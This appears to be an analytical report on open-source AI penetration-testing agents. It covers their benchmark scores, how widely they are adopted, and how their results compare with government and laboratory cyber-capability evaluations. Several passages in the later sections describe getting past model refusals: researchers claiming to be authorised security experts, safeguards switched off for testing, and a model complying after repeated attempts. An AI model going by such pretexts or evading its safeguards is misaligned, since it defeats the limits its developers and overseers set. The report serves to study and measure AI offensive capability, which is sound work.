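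ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps a task list and starts other agents, each with instructions written for its job. These agents are modified copies of Codex, and as many as eight worked at once. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, the harness summarises its progress, clears the conversation and starts a new session. This let ARTEMIS work for 16 hours, and the researchers scored the first ten.

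| Tester | Model | Findings submitted | Valid | Score | Rank (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | – | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS | Several | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 14 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 15 |

The version of ARTEMIS that placed second rotated five models through the supervisor role and used Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. It beat nine of the ten professionals. Its rank does not depend much on the unusual scoring, since it also came second when ranked by severity alone and third by difficulty alone.

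The three results with GPT-5 show the harness's effect more clearly, separately from the model's. ARTEMIS scored 53.2, Codex 38.6 and CyAgent, a simple research agent, 19.4. ARTEMIS beat five professionals and Codex beat two, while CyAgent finished behind everyone. But ARTEMIS had almost no advantage on Cybench, a collection of capture-the-flag tasks. With GPT-5, it solved 18 of the 37 tasks (48.6 percent) and CyAgent solved 17 (45.9 percent), a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The pattern fits Deng's distinction, because a harness that helps by organising long jobs can add little on short tasks.

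Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS to the strength of their models, but this is uncertain because the better version also rotated its supervisors, which may have given it a wider range of ideas. With CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by only four points.

The existing open tools did poorly or did not take part. The researchers excluded PentestGPT and CAI because they considered both only partly autonomous. Incalmo, a research system for attacking networks, got stuck during reconnaissance, and Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task, so none of the three had any findings. MAPTA used GPT-5, but ARTEMIS had no refusals with the same model, so the difference must come from the instructions or other parts of the harness. MAPTA did better than plain Codex on XBOW but worse on a real network.

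ARTEMIS still made mistakes that a human tester would probably have avoided. It reported successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also had trouble with graphical programs, and so missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. But it exploited an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not open its page.

The team also gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed. It found each one with at least one level of hint, which suggests that it had more trouble noticing where to look than carrying out the attack. The same may be true of other failures that developers attribute to a lack of skill.

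The study has several weaknesses. The team scored only one run of each agent setup, so nobody knows how much the rankings would vary between runs. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. An appendix includes findings from an earlier agent run and describes a second version of the harness that the team designed after studying one professional's work on this network. If the scored runs used that version, ARTEMIS had an advantage over the other agents. OpenAI, whose models the team tested, partly funded the research through an unrestricted gift.

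The abstract's cost comparison is also misleading. Shortly after reporting that ARTEMIS placed second, it mentions a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour. The $18 version placed seventh, and almost half of its findings were invalid or duplicates.

The difference in working time is probably the biggest obstacle to crediting ARTEMIS's design for its results. Codex stopped on its own in under 20 minutes, while ARTEMIS had ten hours. Keeping a model working is a real benefit of a harness, but a simple script that restarted Codex might have provided some of it. On XBOW, a second pass raised Codex's total with GPT-5 from 70 tasks to 81. Lin and colleagues did not report a comparison in which Codex was restarted until it had also worked for ten hours.

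## How widely practitioners adopted the tools

Researchers and vendors produced nearly all the test results described so far, so a high score does not show that working testers use a tool. Public evidence of use is mostly indirect. Developers most often cite their project's number of GitHub stars, but any GitHub user can star a project with one click, without downloading it.

### PentestGPT's stars since 2023

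PentestGPT has been on GitHub since February 2023. It had 8,233 stars in May 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, and about 12,500 in April 2026, according to Cankurt. It had 16,500 on 22 November 2026, according to Star History's *GreyDGL/PentestGPT* (2026), a page that charts GitHub stars. The project gained about as many stars between May 2025 and November 2026 as in its first 26 months.

GitHub also publishes daily trending lists of the projects attracting the most attention. PentestGPT appeared on them on 24 days, eight of them between April and June 2023 and six between 17 and 23 December 2025. The 2023 appearances began soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 and more than three months before the preprint, so the program itself attracted the early interest. The December appearances probably reflect the switch to an autonomous agent, which the README described by February 2026.

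One other appearance on the trending list came on 18 November 2023, the day after the developers released a version of PentestGPT for use inside ChatGPT. But the project did not trend between March 2024 and March 2025, although the USENIX paper came out in August 2024. Help Net Security's article of August 2026 had no visible effect either. PentestGPT gained about 4,000 stars between April and November 2026 with only one day on the lists. Much of its growth therefore came from steady interest rather than short bursts.

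### Stars for the newer tools

Strix and Shannon are much younger but have far more stars. Strix has 75,100 (Star History, *usestrix/strix*, 2026) and Shannon has 50,800 (Star History, *KeygraphHQ/shannon*, 2026). CAI has 9,800 (Star History, *aliasrobotics/cai*, 2026). The counts for PentAGI (Star History, *vxcontrol/pentagi*, 2026) and HexStrike AI (Star History, *0x4m4/hexstrike-ai*, 2026) are about seven months older than the others.

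| Tool | Stars | Forks | Contributors | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strix | 75,100 | 8,500 | 79 | 12 November |
| Shannon | 50,800 | 5,900 | 8 | 1 November |
| PentestGPT | 16,500 | 2,900 | 24 | 22 November |
| PentAGI | 15,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 16 April |
| CAI | 9,800 | 1,500 | Unclear | 4 November |
| HexStrike AI | 8,000 | 1,800 | 2 | 13 April |

By May 2026, PentAGI had 16,939 GitHub stars and HexStrike AI had 8,774, according to beam's *Is vxcontrol/pentagi still actively maintained?* (2026) and *Is 0x4m4/hexstrike-ai still actively maintained?* (2026). These counts go out of date quickly. In April, Cankurt called PentAGI the most-starred AI penetration-testing project on GitHub, with about 14,700 stars, but Ecosyste.ms had already recorded 20,060 for Strix in February.

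Much of this growth came in bursts. Changelog Nightly (2026), a newsletter about GitHub projects, reported on 22 February that PentAGI had gained 597 stars in a day and had 7,177 in total. PentAGI had taken more than a year to reach that total, then more than doubled it in the next eight weeks. Strix was on a trending list from 21 to 23 February, and Shannon had topped the list for all programming languages two weeks earlier. People may have been discovering the whole category at that time, with each tool drawing attention to the others.

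Stars do not closely follow test results. CAI has the best contest record of the six tools, yet it gained only nine stars in the week of its November count, while Shannon gained about 1,400 in a similar week. CAI trended on 1 November 2025, the day after the Dragos contest ended. It achieved a better result later that month, when it placed first at Neurogrid, but it did not trend again until February.

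### What a star measures

People star a project to bookmark it, to show their followers what they like, or to encourage the developer, according to Shen and Sood's *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026). A tester who runs Strix every week can add only one star, as can a student who saves the page and never returns. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, by He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), cites earlier research in which stars correlated only moderately with use.

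GitHub stars are also for sale. *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* (Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues, 2025) cites prices of €0.08 for a star from an account that GitHub is likely to delete within a month and €0.80 for one that is harder to detect. A thousand stars would cost between €80 and €800, which a company could easily afford as advertising.

Hao He and colleagues searched 326 million GitHub stars from July 2019 to December 2024 for two suspicious patterns. One was an account that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else. The other was a group of at least 50 accounts and ten projects in which each project received stars from at least half of the accounts within 30 days. The search found about six million suspected fake stars.

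A real user can match either pattern by accident, and sellers sometimes star popular projects to make their accounts look normal. The researchers therefore counted a project as having a fake-star campaign only if it passed two further tests. In at least one month, it had to receive more than 50 suspected fake stars, making up over half of its new stars. Suspected fakes also had to exceed 10 percent of its stars overall. This left 18,617 projects. About 90 percent of them were no longer on GitHub, and most of those were probably malware posing as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

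AI projects were the largest legitimate category among those still online, and they accounted for 25 of the 78 suspected projects that had reached a trending list. But the data ends in December 2024, before five of the six tools in the table were on GitHub, and He and colleagues avoid naming individual projects unless they are obviously malicious. The study is a reason to be careful with star counts in this field, but it is not evidence that any of these developers bought stars.

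A high star count could still lead to real use if it persuaded people to try a tool. Shen and Sood tested this with 622 new Python packages. They asked people they knew to star 100 of them, and bought 50 stars for each of 25 of those. By the end of the campaign, the typical package with bought stars had 69 more stars than the typical package left out of the campaign. Three months later, the extra stars had made no detectable difference to downloads. The experiment shows that a star count can rise without a matching rise in use, but it was too small to rule out a subtle effect, and the effect of a few dozen stars may differ from that of 75,000.

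### Forks and contributors

A fork is a copy of a project in another user's GitHub account. Developers usually make one to change the code, so forks suggest somewhat more involvement than stars. HexStrike AI has about 22 forks for every 100 stars, twice the ratio for Strix. PentestGPT's forks nearly tripled between May 2025 and November 2026, while its stars doubled. But forking takes only one click, many people never change their copy, and both forks and stars can be bought.

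PentestGPT has 24 contributors, meaning people whose changes to the code the developers have accepted, and Shannon has eight. These numbers are very small compared with the tools' star counts, so the many stars do not reflect large groups of people building the tools. The tools may still have many users, because most people who use a program never change it. Contributor counts can also be unreliable, since Star History lists one contributor for CAI and beam's *aliasrobotics/cai* lists 96.

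### What download counts include

Downloads seem to be a closer measure of use than stars, but many are automated. PyPI records a download each time another site copies a package or a security company's bot fetches it for analysis. *SpellBound* (2020) estimated that a package with fewer than 350 downloads a week may never have had a human user. At 350 a week, automated downloads could account for about 3,000 of the 10,000 downloads that Villager, which uses DeepSeek models, received in two months.

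Analysts can remove some of this traffic because PyPI records which program made each download, and some of those programs are known bots. But a script that uses the normal installer looks the same as a person in these records. In a second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to raise the typical package's count of human downloads from about 20 to 100. The higher count had no detectable effect on later downloads.

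Ordinary use can also inflate the download count. Developers can set Strix to check every proposed change to their software, and each check may install the tool again on a fresh machine. A team that proposes 20 changes a day would then add 100 downloads in a working week, even if it had no new users.

PyPI download counts leave out people who install a tool directly from GitHub. In May 2025, the instructions in PentestGPT's README were to install it that way, so a low PyPI count would have been very weak evidence that few people used it. Comparing two tools by downloads is fair only if their users install them in the same way.

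### Which tools Kali Linux packages

Many penetration testers work on Kali Linux, which comes with hundreds of security programs. Its maintainers also keep an online collection of more programs that users can install with a single command. Being included in that collection is better evidence of adoption than GitHub stars, because someone with relevant expertise has decided that the tool is worth packaging.

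Kali Linux (2025) lists HexStrike AI among the new tools in version 2025.4, which Kali's release history dates to 12 December 2025. The release came five months after HexStrike AI appeared on GitHub and three months after Check Point reported criminals' interest in it. HexStrike AI suits Kali because it depends on other security programs, many of which Kali already includes.

The previous version, 2025.3, came out on 23 September. According to Red Hot Cyber, it added Google's Gemini CLI, a general command-line assistant, and two connectors: llm-tools-nmap, which lets a model run a popular network scanner, and mcp-kali-server, which connects an AI agent to Kali. Version 2026.1 came out on 24 March 2026 with eight new tools. PT Security's *8 new tools in Kali Linux 2026.1* (2026) lists MetasploitMCP, a connector to the well-known attack program Metasploit, but none of the other tools in the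 table above.

In these three releases, Kali's maintainers mostly chose small connectors for general assistants over complete agents such as PentAGI or Strix. That could reflect a preference for simple tools, but connectors are also easier to package than an agent like PentAGI, which has a web interface and its own database that somebody would have to maintain. Packaging also does not show how many people use a tool. HexStrike AI, for example, went into the online collection, so Kali users have it only if they install it.

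### Surveys and contests

Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, reports that the share of hackers in its surveys who use AI tools rose from 64 percent in 2023 to 82 percent in 2026. The figures cover AI tools in general, so a tester who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a report counts as a user, as does one who uses PentAGI to attack a network. Nearly all of the 82 percent could be using general assistants rather than any of these open-source tools.

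At the 2026 Hack The Box event, 17 of the top 25 finishers used agents. This is good evidence that strong players find agents useful, but they may have used plain coding agents rather than the open-source penetration testing tools. To measure adoption of those tools, a survey would have to name them and ask whether people had used them on a client's system or just tried them once at home.

### Use in real work

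CAI's developers make the boldest claim about adoption, writing that "thousands of individual users and hundreds of organizations" already use the framework, in a description reposted in Daily AI News' *aliasrobotics/cai*. They do not name the organisations there or explain what counts as using CAI. Alias Robotics requires a licence for commercial work, so it could publish its number of paying customers, which would be much better evidence.

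Alias Robotics also describes using CAI to audit its own website. The website was a real system rather than a practice target, but the company was both tester and client, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to accept the risk or trust the findings.

Outside the development teams, theartificialq tested Strix, and Help Net Security reviewed Shannon and CAI. Both ran the tools themselves and gave mixed verdicts. Their accounts are more informative than any star count because they describe what went wrong. However, both used deliberately vulnerable targets, where nobody was paying for the report and an accident would have done no harm.

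Public accounts probably understate how much testers use these tools in paid work. Confidentiality agreements often prevent testers from describing a job, and some may not want clients to know that an agent did part of the work. Attackers have no such agreements and do not need a client's permission, so the server that ran CyberStrikeAI during the FortiGate campaign is weak evidence of adoption by professionals.

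### Scope and liability

FireCompass criticises free tools for not keeping agents within the systems a client has authorised. The company says its own product checks every action before running it, by default blocks actions that change or delete data, limits the rate of requests and lets an operator stop all the agents at once.

An agent can lock a customer's account or write to a live database. FireCompass says that responsibility for such errors falls on the engineer who installed the free tool, whereas a commercial supplier accepts it by contract. The use-at-your-own-risk notice in PentestGPT's 2025 README supports the claim about free tools. A commercial supplier's liability depends on the contract, so a client should check how much the supplier accepts.

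FireCompass makes these points to sell a rival product, and its comparison of that product with free tools is too one-sided to take at face value. The company gives itself a "Yes" in all 25 rows and gives the free tools "No" in 12 and "Partial" in 13. One "No" is for guidance on repairs, although Strix's developers say their tool helps users "find and fix" vulnerabilities. FireCompass concedes that free tools suit skilled teams with a narrow research task.

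Keygraph, Shannon's developer, shares its rivals' worry about damage. It warns users not to run Shannon on live systems, and it has no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. The warning rules out Shannon for testers whose clients want a live website examined, unless the client can provide a separate copy of the site.

### False alarms and cost

FireCompass also claims that 50 to 70 percent of findings are false when a model's output goes unchecked, compared with less than 2 percent for its own product, but it gives no data for either figure. Conde and colleagues ran Strix and PentAGI with the same model and measured false-finding rates of about 5 percent for Strix and 30 percent for PentAGI, so 50 to 70 percent is a poor estimate for tools that test their findings. Still, at PentAGI's rate, a tester with 20 findings would have to find and discard about six false ones before sending the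 report.

Model fees are probably a smaller obstacle. Cankurt notes that running several agents in parallel increases the bill faster, but even the higher estimate for a full Shannon run is a small fraction of the price of a human test. The tester's time is likely to cost more than the model, especially if the agent gets stuck or produces many false findings.

### Client data

Improving the agent does less to solve the problem of confidentiality, because an agent has to send the results of its commands to a model, and those results can include a client's passwords, customer records and unpublished flaws. If an outside company runs the model, the client's data leaves the network. Cankurt, who does not sell a competing tool, recommends running models on the tester's own hardware for sensitive work but warns that they are less capable, sometimes much less.

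In May 2025, PentestGPT's developers collected logs only from users who switched the feature on, but the version that Help Net Security described in August 2026 sends usage reports unless users switch them off. Switching them off does not stop the agent from sending command output to the company that runs the model.

The autonomous version of PentestGPT relies on Claude Code or Codex, while the older copilot can also use models that run on the user's own computer. A tester who cannot send client data to an outside company may therefore have to use the copilot and type the commands by hand.

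## How the community's results compare with tests by laboratories and governments

The scores of these tools also matter to governments and researchers who want to know how fast AI systems are getting better at hacking. Most evidence on that comes from AI laboratories, which test their own models, and from government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by AISI, states that the institute was founded in 2023 and studied more than 30 advanced systems in its first two years or so. A free tool's score can help check these results, but the check is weaker if a laboratory paid for the work, supplied the model or did the scoring.

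### Who paid, who supplied the model and who kept the score

The table applies four questions to the best-known results of four tools, with AISI for comparison.

| Project | Who funded the developers | Who controlled the model | Who built the test | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT, 2023 benchmark | Mostly universities; one author also worked at Alias Robotics | OpenAI and Google | Hack The Box and VulnHub; the authors chose the machines and defined the sub-tasks | The authors |
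| hackingBuddyGPT | Mainly TU Wien, with support from GitHub in 2024 | OpenAI; no outside company for downloaded copies of Llama3 | The authors | The authors' software |
| CAI, 2025 contests | Alias Robotics | Anthropic in March, mainly Alias Robotics in autumn | Contest organisers | Contest organisers |
| Shannon, XBOW score | Keygraph | Anthropic in most of Keygraph's tests | XBOW, with changes by Keygraph | Keygraph |
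| AISI | UK government | The models' developers | AISI and contractors | AISI |

None of the four tools was independent in every respect. CAI had the best outside scoring, but its developer sells subscriptions. hackingBuddyGPT's tests with Llama3 relied least on a laboratory's continued cooperation, because Meta cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. But the larger Llama3 solved only three of the 12 machines without hints, so those tests were a poor guide to what the strongest models could do. Deng and colleagues list AWS, Huawei and ByteDance among PentestGPT's industry partners. All three develop language models, though the study tested only models from OpenAI and Google.

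AISI has its own funding and does its own scoring, but it needs a laboratory's cooperation to test a model before release or with its safeguards switched off. The security company SpecterOps designed and built simulated networks for AISI's tests, according to a quotation from AISI on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*. SpecterOps is also among the first members of an OpenAI programme that gives selected security firms access to its models, according to SpecterOps' *Secure your AI Enterprise*. This does not show that OpenAI influenced the tests, but a table of community tools would list such a connection.

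The community's clearest advantage is openness. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that AISI and OpenAI had not released their capture-the-flag tasks, so nobody else could run them. By contrast, anyone can rebuild hackingBuddyGPT's machines or read Shannon's logs.

### The results side by side

AISI uses two kinds of test, narrow tasks and cyber ranges. The narrow tasks resemble capture-the-flag exercises and have four levels, from "technical non-expert" to "expert", which means more than ten years' experience. The cyber ranges are simulated company networks. The Last Ones, for example, has about 20 hosts and requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GOAD has five hosts and requires five to ten steps.

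AISI's harness for The Last Ones is a standard agent loop with Kali Linux's programs and some extra security tools, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). It therefore works much like the community's agents, and the main differences are the models, the targets and the budget of up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Date | Community result | Laboratory or government result | Comparison |
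|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An agent becomes root on a practice Linux machine | Models complete under 9% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks | Both found limited ability, on different tasks |
| December 2024 | A simple agent solves 95% of a set of school-level tasks | Google DeepMind had reported 29% on the same collection | Community later and much higher |
| March 2025 | CAI and three other agents solve 19 of 20 contest tasks | No model completes an AISI expert-level task before April | About the same time, on different tasks |
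| November 2025 | CAI captures 41 of 45 flags at Neurogrid | OpenAI reports 76% on capture-the-flag tasks, up from 27% in August | Same direction, on different tasks |
| February 2026 | PentestGPT version 2 takes over four of five GOAD hosts | AISI estimates internally that task length doubles every 4.7 months | Community published first, but measured something else |
| April–May 2026 | Strix with GLM 5.1 finds roughly eight of 14 flaws | Claude Mythos Preview completes The Last Ones in three of ten runs, then six of ten | Different models and abilities |
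| July 2026 | Codex with GPT-5.5 averages 92% on XBOW | AISI had reported in May that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs | Official result first, same direction |

The 2023 experiments mostly confirmed what OpenAI had already published. In its March 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document on the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI attributed the model's weakness in cyber operations to hallucination and a limited context window. PentestGPT's developers found similar problems that summer when they counted false commands and lost context. The community's main addition was a working agent. *A Survey of Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (da Silva and Westphall, 2024) summarises the July 2023 experiment, in which a GPT-3.5 agent gained root access several times but could not carry out a multi-step attack. AISI's cyber testing that year started with questions in a chat window.

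By 2025, scores on laboratory and government tests were rising quickly. The success rate on AISI's apprentice-level tasks, which suit people with one to three years' experience, had reached about 50 percent, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the government department that runs AISI. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that OpenAI's scores rose by 49 points in three months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

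Community tests also showed a rise, but a smaller one. When Deng's team replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5.2, the XBOW scores of four older tools rose by 11 points on average, and plain Codex's score rose by 12.5. OpenAI tested different models on different tasks, so the figures do not conflict. Codex also had much less room for improvement, because it already solved 67 percent of the XBOW tasks with GPT-5.

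### Measuring the speed of progress

AISI's main measure of speed is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability. It expresses length as the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had an 80 percent chance on tasks of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. If D is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of:

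2^(12/D)

A doubling time of eight months means growth of 2.8 times a year, and one of 4.7 months means 5.9 times a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May 2026 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had then exceeded both trends.

A percentage on a fixed benchmark cannot provide this kind of growth rate. The rise from 67 to 92 percent on XBOW shows that newer models fail fewer short tasks, but not how much longer a task they could handle. Petrov and Volkov did estimate a time horizon, of about one hour, from a contest held in March 2025, eight months before AISI's November estimate. However, they used a 50 percent chance of success and the times of median contest participants, so their figure cannot be compared directly with AISI's 80 percent horizon.

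AISI's measure also has weaknesses. Only six of its tasks take eight hours or more, and most of its human times are experts' estimates rather than measured times. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. High success rates are a problem for XBOW too.

### What the 2026 ranges added

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of attempts at expert-level tasks. On a test range called The Last Ones, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten runs. Neither range had active defenders or penalised a model for setting off alarms. GOAD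 has the same limitation, so the official results were no better than the community's as evidence of how a model would perform against a well-defended company.

AISI addressed part of this with Zero Energy, a network with normal corporate protections and no planted route for an attacker. The models started without login details and had to obtain a scrambled copy of an administrator's password. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

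Zero Energy was still easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a router error that let the models reach internal services without breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' protections for passwords, and no security team was watching. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a commercial evaluation from September, found that the same model did not successfully attack any fully hardened targets. Both results could be correct because the evaluations used different targets, but targets described as "hardened" vary widely in difficulty.

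A year earlier, ARTEMIS had faced a network that had no planted flaws and, unlike Zero Energy, had real users. But ARTEMIS only had to find flaws somewhere on a large network, while the Astra models had to take over a specific part of a protected network.

Official tests also examine how much AI helps a person, which the tools' developers have hardly studied. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to test how access to AI affected less skilled people's performance on security challenges. The trial had 157 participants and ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Alias Robotics studied a similar question in its bug bounty trial of CAI, but without a comparison group.

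### Who cites the tools, and for what

*Cybench* links the early tools to later evaluations. Zhang and colleagues collected 40 tasks from four professional-level contests and tested eight models on them. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5 percent of the tasks. Without hints, no model solved a task that took the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. Lin and Jones, who worked on *Cybench*, later used it to test ARTEMIS.

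Zhang and colleagues cite PentestGPT and the early work behind hackingBuddyGPT as evidence that agents can execute exploits "without any humans in the loop". This is true of hackingBuddyGPT but not of the original PentestGPT, whose users ran every command. The mistake probably comes partly from PentestGPT's own paper, in which Deng and colleagues write that the model completes the whole test "autonomously" right after explaining that they carried out its suggestions themselves.

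The other citation comes closer to evidence of influence. In their ethics statement, Zhang and colleagues weigh whether to release an agent that criminals could use. One reason they give for releasing it is that Happe and Cito had already published similar code, so another release would add little risk. But they give several other reasons, including the long history of open attack software and the need for reproducible research, and might well have released *Cybench* anyway. The reason based on earlier code also depends only on that code's existence, not on how well hackingBuddyGPT performed.

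There is less evidence that the community's work influenced AISI. Its April, May and July 2026 posts on cyber capability do not mention any of the seven tools. In May, AISI supported its growth estimate with figures from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a software task AI can complete. Short posts contain few references, so the omission does not prove that AISI's staff ignored the tools, but the posts provide no evidence that a community score changed a test or a warning.

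Misuse of these tools may have influenced governments more than the tools' test scores did. A Help Net Security article mentions advice from CISA, the US cyber defence agency, and others on defending against "agentic offensive frameworks". The article names no frameworks, but HexStrike AI and CyberStrikeAI would fit the description. If such tools prompted the advice, governments were treating them as possible weapons rather than as evidence of AI hacking ability.

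### Models that the tools cannot use

Community tools can only use models that their users can download or reach through a provider. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected defensive partners under its Project Glasswing programme (Airbus Protect, 2026). People outside the programme could not run Strix or PentAGI with the model, so they could not check AISI's results even roughly.

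At first, this probably put outsiders at little disadvantage. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that sceptics argue GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Dhakal's team ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten runs, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. The newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six, but with only ten runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

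The restrictions mattered more in the autumn. The public version of GPT-6 Astra declines advanced offensive work, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, while approved defenders can get looser limits, according to Alex Goryachev's personal blog. OpenAI said that the public GPT-6.2 Astra has stricter limits than the version AISI tested and requires separate verification for its cyber functions, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that its researchers disabled these safeguards, so the results do not reflect what the public can use.

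Such limits would matter most for tools that try to exploit a flaw before reporting it. If the model refused to write the exploit, Shannon could find a real flaw in the source code and still omit it from the report. The resulting low score would be weak evidence that the model lacked the ability to exploit the flaw.

Refusals by models have affected this research from the start. da Silva and Westphall note that commercial models' filters affected some of the July 2023 results. When Zhang and colleagues met refusals in early trials, they told the models that they were security experts doing an authorised challenge. After that, only two Claude models refused any task. In the ARTEMIS study, however, Claude Code and MAPTA refused the whole task.

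These cases show that refusals happen, but not how much they lower a tool's score on the newest models. Someone with verified access could measure this by running the same tool on the same tasks with an ordinary account and a verified one. Until then, a community score with a public Astra model is best read as a measure of what an unverified user can get from it. This is still useful, because many attackers would also be unverified, but it differs from the underlying ability that AISI measures.

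### How far open-weight models fill the gap

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid most of these restrictions. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two of them with closed models.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
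| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

For most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. The longer delays on The Last Ones matter for penetration testing because testing a company network requires long chains of steps. AISI considers this evidence weaker, since it has only a few ranges and cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long task. AISI also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so their true delay may be slightly shorter.

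The models rarely refused. DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some narrow tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but complied after a few repeated attempts. The models were also cheaper than Claude Opus. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A tester could buy about 71 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, though repeating a run helps only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stops.

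theartificialq had already found a hint that open-weight models were close behind in April, three months before AISI's comparison, when GLM 5.1 beat GPT-5.4 inside Strix, though perhaps through persistence as much as skill.

AISI warns that its July result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports on a later joint British and American evaluation that supports this caution. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block these tasks.

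The UK's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless expects open models with abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, based on a delay of four to six months. Astra was released in September 2026, so that delay would end between January and March 2027. If the forecast is right, users of Strix or PentAGI will then need no laboratory's permission to test abilities that AISI measured in December, and criminals will also be able to use those abilities.

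### Early signal or echo

The evidence that the community gave an early signal comes mainly from a few research projects. Happe and Cito had a working agent in July 2023. A 2025 paper described Cochise attacking a Windows network, before AISI published its 2026 paper on its ranges. Turtayev's team showed in December 2024 that a low official score could not rule out high ability. An official who read these papers as they appeared would have had good reason to expect agents to improve quickly, even without confidential information.

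But none of these results came from Strix, Shannon, PentAGI or HexStrike AI, which attracted far more attention in 2025 and 2026. The early results were also small, and were more useful for deciding what researchers should measure next than for judging how fast AI hacking ability was growing.

The opposing argument is that the tools' results mostly reflected model releases, since scores rose with newer models even when the tools' designs stayed the same. Laboratories and AISI can also test a model before its public release, so community scores for closed models will usually come later. This argument fits most of the 2026 results well. Some older tools reflected even the model releases poorly, because their harnesses hid much of what the newer models could do.

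A late result can still be a useful check. Laboratories have reasons to exaggerate abilities that make a product seem powerful and to play down those that might attract regulation. Dhakal's team published runs with GPT-5.5 that gave outsiders evidence independent of OpenAI's account of its own model. Early access to models did not make official forecasts reliable. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.
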